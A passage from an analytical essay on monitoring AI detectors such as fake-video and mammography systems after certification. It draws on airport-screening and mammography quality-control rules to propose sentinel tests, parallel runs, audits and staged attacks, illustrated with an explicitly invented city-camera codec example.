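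Rao and colleagues list several open questions, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a re-evaluation. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but it sets no interval for measuring performance, and its trigger for reassessment is poorly suited to drift. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies that monitor their own compliance. That worry applies with some force to systems that the same company has also assessed alone.

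The NIST report records obstacles raised by workshop participants and in papers, but it does not measure how often each one causes a monitoring programme to fail. People who attend a workshop on monitoring may well take it more seriously than most, so the average deployer could be worse prepared than these accounts suggest.

### The case for a fixed certificate

Given all this, a regulator might be tempted to void a certificate whenever anything changes. There are good reasons not to.

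The most obvious problem with retesting after every scanner change is cost. Suppose 200 hospitals use a mammography detector and each replaces or updates a scanner twice a year, which makes 400 retests. Detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity would take about 15,500 screens per retest, or 6.2 million a year. Only large companies could pay for that, and many hospitals do not screen enough women to supply the data. The Omnibus cites duplicated testing and compliance costs, especially for small companies, as reasons for asking standards bodies to write shared standards.

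A fixed test also makes detectors comparable. If one company tests against this year's fakes and another against last year's, a buyer can't tell whether the difference in their scores comes from the detectors or the fakes. Constant retesting on fresh data would make detectors less comparable, unless testers also ran every detector on a common set of inputs.

Legal certainty matters to buyers as well as sellers. A hospital needs to know whether it may legally use a detector on the day it switches it on. If a certificate lapsed with every software update to a scanner, the hospital might have to stop using a detector that still worked well, or delay a security update to keep the certificate. After an accident, a court can establish which version the notified body examined and what the provider promised, which is much harder when the product and the test both change every week.

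These arguments justify keeping the certificate fixed as a record of one version under stated conditions, but not relying on its error rates under other conditions. Annex VII already lets a notified body write conditions for validity into a certificate, and requires it to include the information needed to control the system in use. To show where the error rates apply, the certificate could name the scanner models, software versions and codecs that the provider tested. Listing only the makers would not be enough, since Google's system recalled far more women on one Hologic scanner model than on another.

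A hospital could check its equipment against such a list before each purchase or update, but a video platform could check only the part of the chain it owns.

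## How to re-evaluate a detector in service

An operator can use a list of approved equipment to see that a scanner or codec has changed, but only a test can show how the change affected the detector. Airports and X-ray departments have the same problem with their machines, and their regulators require routine checks between formal approvals. An operator can build most of a testing regime for detectors from these checks, though some fit better than others.

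### An inventory from sensor to score

The operator first records everything that can alter an input or its verdict: the camera or scanner model, its software version and settings, the codec and its quality setting, the decoder, the resizing step, the detector version and the threshold. The operator also dates each change so that staff can match a jump in scores to what changed that week.

The EU keeps a similar record for airport security equipment. Under its rules as they stood in 2023, a database lists each approved machine by hardware version, detection algorithm and, where necessary, system software, and airports must install the listed versions (European Commission, 2023). In April 2024, the Commission suspended its approval of the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX baggage scanner with detection algorithm 20-50-00. Because the decision specified the algorithm version, an airport could check whether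 its own scanners ran it.

An inventory misses any change that nobody reports. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) note in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* that arrangements for handling silent vendor updates to models are still immature. A contract can oblige a vendor to announce updates, but it does not bind the makers of users' phones. The operator therefore also needs a test that picks up unreported changes.

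### Known inputs in the live chain

Radiology departments run such a test with a phantom, a block that imitates part of the body and contains test objects. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires mammography clinics that use film to image a phantom at least once a week. The image must reach a minimum score, and its darkness and contrast must stay close to their usual values. Clinics with digital machines follow a programme much like the one their manufacturer recommends. A mobile machine must pass an image-quality test at each new location before staff examine anyone.

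According to FDA guidance, staff must image the weekly phantom under the same conditions they use for patients with an average breast. The same principle applies to the known inputs in a sentinel set. If the operator stores sentinel clips that the old codec has already processed and passes them straight to the detector, they bypass the new codec, so the test cannot reveal a problem with it. The operator should instead store uncompressed clips and feed them to the encoder. To test the lens and sensor as well, the operator needs a physical target, such as a mannequin for a pedestrian detector.

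The number of clips depends on how small a change the operator wants to notice. Suppose the test has a 5% chance of signalling a change when there is none and an 80% chance of catching a change when there is one. Noticing a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4% then takes nearly 200 known real clips by an exact calculation. The formula used earlier for mammograms gives about 170, but it is rough when the operator expects only one or two false positives. Six known fakes would usually reveal a fall in the true-positive rate from 75% to 20%. A few dozen are still worth having, because 40 would usually reveal a fall to 55% as well.

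Comparing scores is more sensitive than counting alarms. The same clips have already been through the old chain, so the operator can subtract each clip's old score from its new one. Suppose a new codec raises scores by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between clips. With only 25 clips, the average change is five times its standard error of 0.1.

Airports also insert known threats into live work. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are too rare to give screeners this feedback. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

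Threat image projection is an incomplete precedent because it mainly tests people. Some airports use software that clears simple bags without showing them to a screener. European Commission rules forbid that software to clear a test image, so every test image goes to a person and nobody learns whether the software would have missed the threat. A sentinel set needs to test the detector's own decisions.

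### Old and new equipment side by side

Before replacing a codec or camera, the operator can run the old and new chains in parallel on the same live inputs and act only on the old chain's verdicts. Unlike a stored sentinel set, this shows how the new chain handles current content. The run should include night, bad weather and busy periods, because encoders compress these differently. The run will contain few real targets, so the operator has to add known ones to both chains.

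An operator can easily run two codecs in parallel by encoding each clip twice. A hospital cannot X-ray every woman twice to compare two scanners, because of the extra radiation. It can instead scan phantoms (test objects that imitate tissue) on both machines, or compare similar groups of patients on each. When a detector is new, the hospital can run it silently, without using its output in patient care, as Kelly and colleagues did in London.

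Two existing rules come close to this practice, but neither requires old and new equipment to process the same inputs. Under the US rules, a medical physicist must evaluate a mammography machine after installation, reassembly or a major repair, and the clinic must correct every problem before using the machine. EU countries may try out a new airport screening method for up to 18 months, or 30 with an extension, if overall security does not suffer. They must send the Commission a progress report at least every six months.

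### Auditing inputs that raised no alarm

A sentinel set contains only the failures its makers thought of. To find other failures, people have to check a random sample of the inputs that the detector passed. For example, EU airport rules require any walk-through metal detector ordered since January 2007 to be able to sound an alarm for an adjustable percentage of people who did not trigger it.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose the same for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. Hospitals usually find reading errors by auditing radiologists' reports, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the image. Nash and colleagues don't expect incident reports alone to be enough, because staff rarely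 report incidents with medical devices. The proposal is untested, and UK law still requires a person to sign off each report.

When targets are rare, an audit of unflagged clips cannot measure how many the detector misses. If one clip in a thousand is fake, 1,000 unflagged clips contain on average 0.25 missed fakes for the invented detector as tested, and 0.8 in Case B, where the codec has weakened the trace. The audit can still find unfamiliar kinds of failure, and a single missed fake can be enough to start an investigation.

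Auditors can find more missed fakes by concentrating on clips that score just below the threshold. For the invented detector as tested, scores from 1.33 to 2.33 cover 8% of real clips and 81% of missed fakes. In Case B, the same range covers only 46% of missed fakes, so part of the sample should remain random.

People are also imperfect auditors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Mixing known fakes into the audit raises the share of fakes and shows how well the auditors are doing. Examining videos more closely may not help, since the volunteers tested by Liu and colleagues did no better than if they had called every clip fake. Auditors should instead check where a clip came from, for example by comparing it with the camera's own stored recording.

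### Hidden tests and staged attacks

Developers can train a detector on any test whose answers they know. Liu and colleagues prevent this by keeping their benchmark's labels on a server that returns only overall results. A developer could still recover some labels by changing one verdict at a time and seeing how the overall result changes, so the server should also limit submissions and round the results it returns.

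Operators also need to replace hidden tests regularly. Where airports project whole prerecorded bags, the EU rules require a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same bag twice within 12 months. National authorities must check that the libraries are up to date. A detector operator could likewise add fakes from current generators every few months and retire the oldest.

The testing of explosive-detection dogs is one of the closest precedents for staging attacks on a detector in service. EU rules require handlers to test a dog at random times throughout its deployment, using approved samples. The dog's approval lasts at most 12 months, compared with four or five years for a certificate under the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) lets an airport either visit a supplier every three years or check its deliveries unpredictably, at least every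 three months or on 20% of deliveries. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2008/300*, the EU's basic aviation-security law also provides for unannounced inspections by the Commission.

These checks rely on surprise and don't adapt to the particular dog or supplier, whereas an attacker can adapt to a particular detector. The operator therefore needs a team that tries to beat the current version through the live chain, both by hiding fakes and by making real clips look fake. The team should record what it knew and what resources it had each time, so that results can be compared from year to year. It should repeat the test after every new detector version, and also at a fixed interval because attack methods improve even if the detector stays the same.

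### Deciding in advance what to do

At the workshops described by Rao and colleagues, one participant said it was unclear what the plan is "when an anomaly is detected". US mammography clinics must act when a measurement falls outside its action limits, which the eCFR defines as the lowest and highest acceptable values. If the weekly phantom test fails, the clinic must fix the problem before examining anyone else with the faulty component, but it has 30 days to correct an inaccurate tube voltage.

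A detector operator can write similar rules for combinations of results.

| Known real inputs flagged | Known targets caught | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | As many or more | Scores have risen | Raise the threshold, then retest with other inputs |
| Fewer | Fewer | Scores have fallen | Lower the threshold, then retest with other inputs |
| As many or more | Fewer | The chain is destroying evidence | Restore the old setting or retrain, and restrict use meanwhile |
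| As many | As many, but live alarms rise | More targets, or new content | Review the flagged inputs |
| As many | As many, but an audit or staged attack finds misses | A new kind of target or attack | Add examples to the tests, retrain, and restrict use meanwhile |

The rules should also set a deadline for withdrawing the detector. If no threshold keeps both error rates within their limits by then, the operator stops using it.

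Restricting a detector's use is an alternative to shutting it down. When the European Commission suspended the HI-SCAN configuration, it had information that the scanner did not meet the standard for which it was approved, but it still let airports use installed units if each liquid container held no more than 330 ml. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) then imposed a 100 ml limit on every approved scanner of that class from September 2024, until revised versions passed new tests. In July 2025, about 700 such scanners were in use or being installed in 21 EU countries, according to Agence Europe's *Around 700 scanners in use or being installed at EU airports* (2025).

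Lifting a restriction can take much longer than imposing one. In *Europe's airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025), the airport trade body ACI EUROPE welcomed the EU's re-approval of one manufacturer's scanners in July 2025, three months after the UK re-approved them. Other manufacturers were still waiting, with no date for their tests. ACI EUROPE represents airports that had paid for the equipment, but the dates support its complaint about delay.

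### An invented camera network changes its codec

Suppose a city records its street cameras at a central station and uses the hypothetical fake-video detector to check that nobody has replaced a camera's feed with generated footage. The detector examines 10,000 clips a day, half of them filmed at night. At its threshold of 2.33, it wrongly flags about 100 real clips a day. To save storage, the city plans to switch from H.264 to H.265.

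The inventory shows that the station encodes every feed, so engineers can insert sentinel clips just before the encoder. They use 200 real clips and 40 fakes filmed by day, and the same numbers filmed at night. The written rules require action if the detector flags five or more of the 200 real clips or catches 25 or fewer of the 40 fakes. If the clips are freshly chosen and the detector hasn't changed, each limit has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

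| Codec, clips and threshold | Real clips flagged, of 200 | Fakes caught, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Old codec, day or night, 2.33 | 2 | 30 |
| New codec, day, 2.33 | 7 | 35 |
| New codec, night, 2.33 | 2 | 8 |
| New codec, day, 2.83 | 2 | 30 |

In daytime footage, the new codec raises every score by 0.5, as in Case A, so the engineers raise the daytime threshold to 2.83 and confirm the result with other clips. At night, the codec smooths away sensor noise and much of the forensic trace, as in Case B. No threshold can fix that, so the city keeps H.264 at night while the engineers look for an H.265 quality setting that preserves the trace.

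Without these tests, the city would only have seen false alarms rise from about 100 a day to 220. The obvious response would have been to raise the threshold to 2.83 for all clips. That would have cut false alarms to about 60 a day, fewer than before the switch, but the detector would have caught only 9% of fakes at night.

Suppose three months later the sentinel results are unchanged, but an auditor finds a clip that does not match the recording on the camera's memory card. It came from a new generator. The engineers make 30 more clips with that generator, and the detector catches four. Following the rules, they retrain the detector, and until the new version passes, staff compare a larger random sample of feeds with the memory cards.

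### Objections to the regime

Sentinel sets can become outdated, and their contents can leak to a vendor who then trains on them. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues raised the more general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. Keeping the clips secret and replacing them regularly reduces the risk, but replacing them makes results harder to compare over time. Running the old and new sets together once solves most of this problem. Inspection tools need checking too. US rules require the radiation meters that physicists use on mammography machines to be calibrated at least every two years, and someone should recheck a sentinel set's labels just as regularly.

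Recalibration can hide a loss of detection, as it would have in the city and as it did with the motion-vector classifier that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested. The remedy is to bar anyone from approving a new threshold until the detector has passed a test on known fakes at that threshold.

People ignore alarms that come too often. If an operator tests ten groups of cameras every week with fresh clips and a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect 26 false alarms a year. Requiring a second failure on other clips before anyone acts cuts that to about one. This delays detection somewhat, because a test that catches a change 80% of the time does so twice in a row only 64% of the time. A fixed sentinel set causes fewer false alarms, since an unchanged chain should give the same clips nearly the same scores each week. Sequential tests are another option.

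Small operators that cannot do all this alone can share some of the work, as British airports do by using a government-approved set of threat images, described in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*. Operators who use the same detector could also pay jointly for staged attacks. Each must still send the sentinel clips through its own chain, but all 480 clips in the city's test add less than 5% to one day's work. The audit takes staff more than three hours a week if they check 100 clips at two minutes each. Shared testing can also create queues. The 2026 aviation regulation postponed an upgrade of explosive-trace detectors by at least a year because government laboratories had not finished testing the new algorithms. An operator that cannot run even the sentinel test should not let the detector make decisions without human review.

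Known fakes do not represent the next attacker's, and this problem has no full solution. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Skyra-RL did well on fakes from the generator LTX-2 but ranked those from three other tools worse than chance. A sentinel set made only with LTX-2 would not have revealed this. Reporting results separately for each generator helps, as does adding new generators soon after their release, but no set can include a generator that does not exist yet. Sentinel fakes can show whether a codec or camera still preserves the evidence the detector relied on when it was certified, but the operator should not report the share of sentinel fakes the detector catches as the share of all fakes it catches in service.
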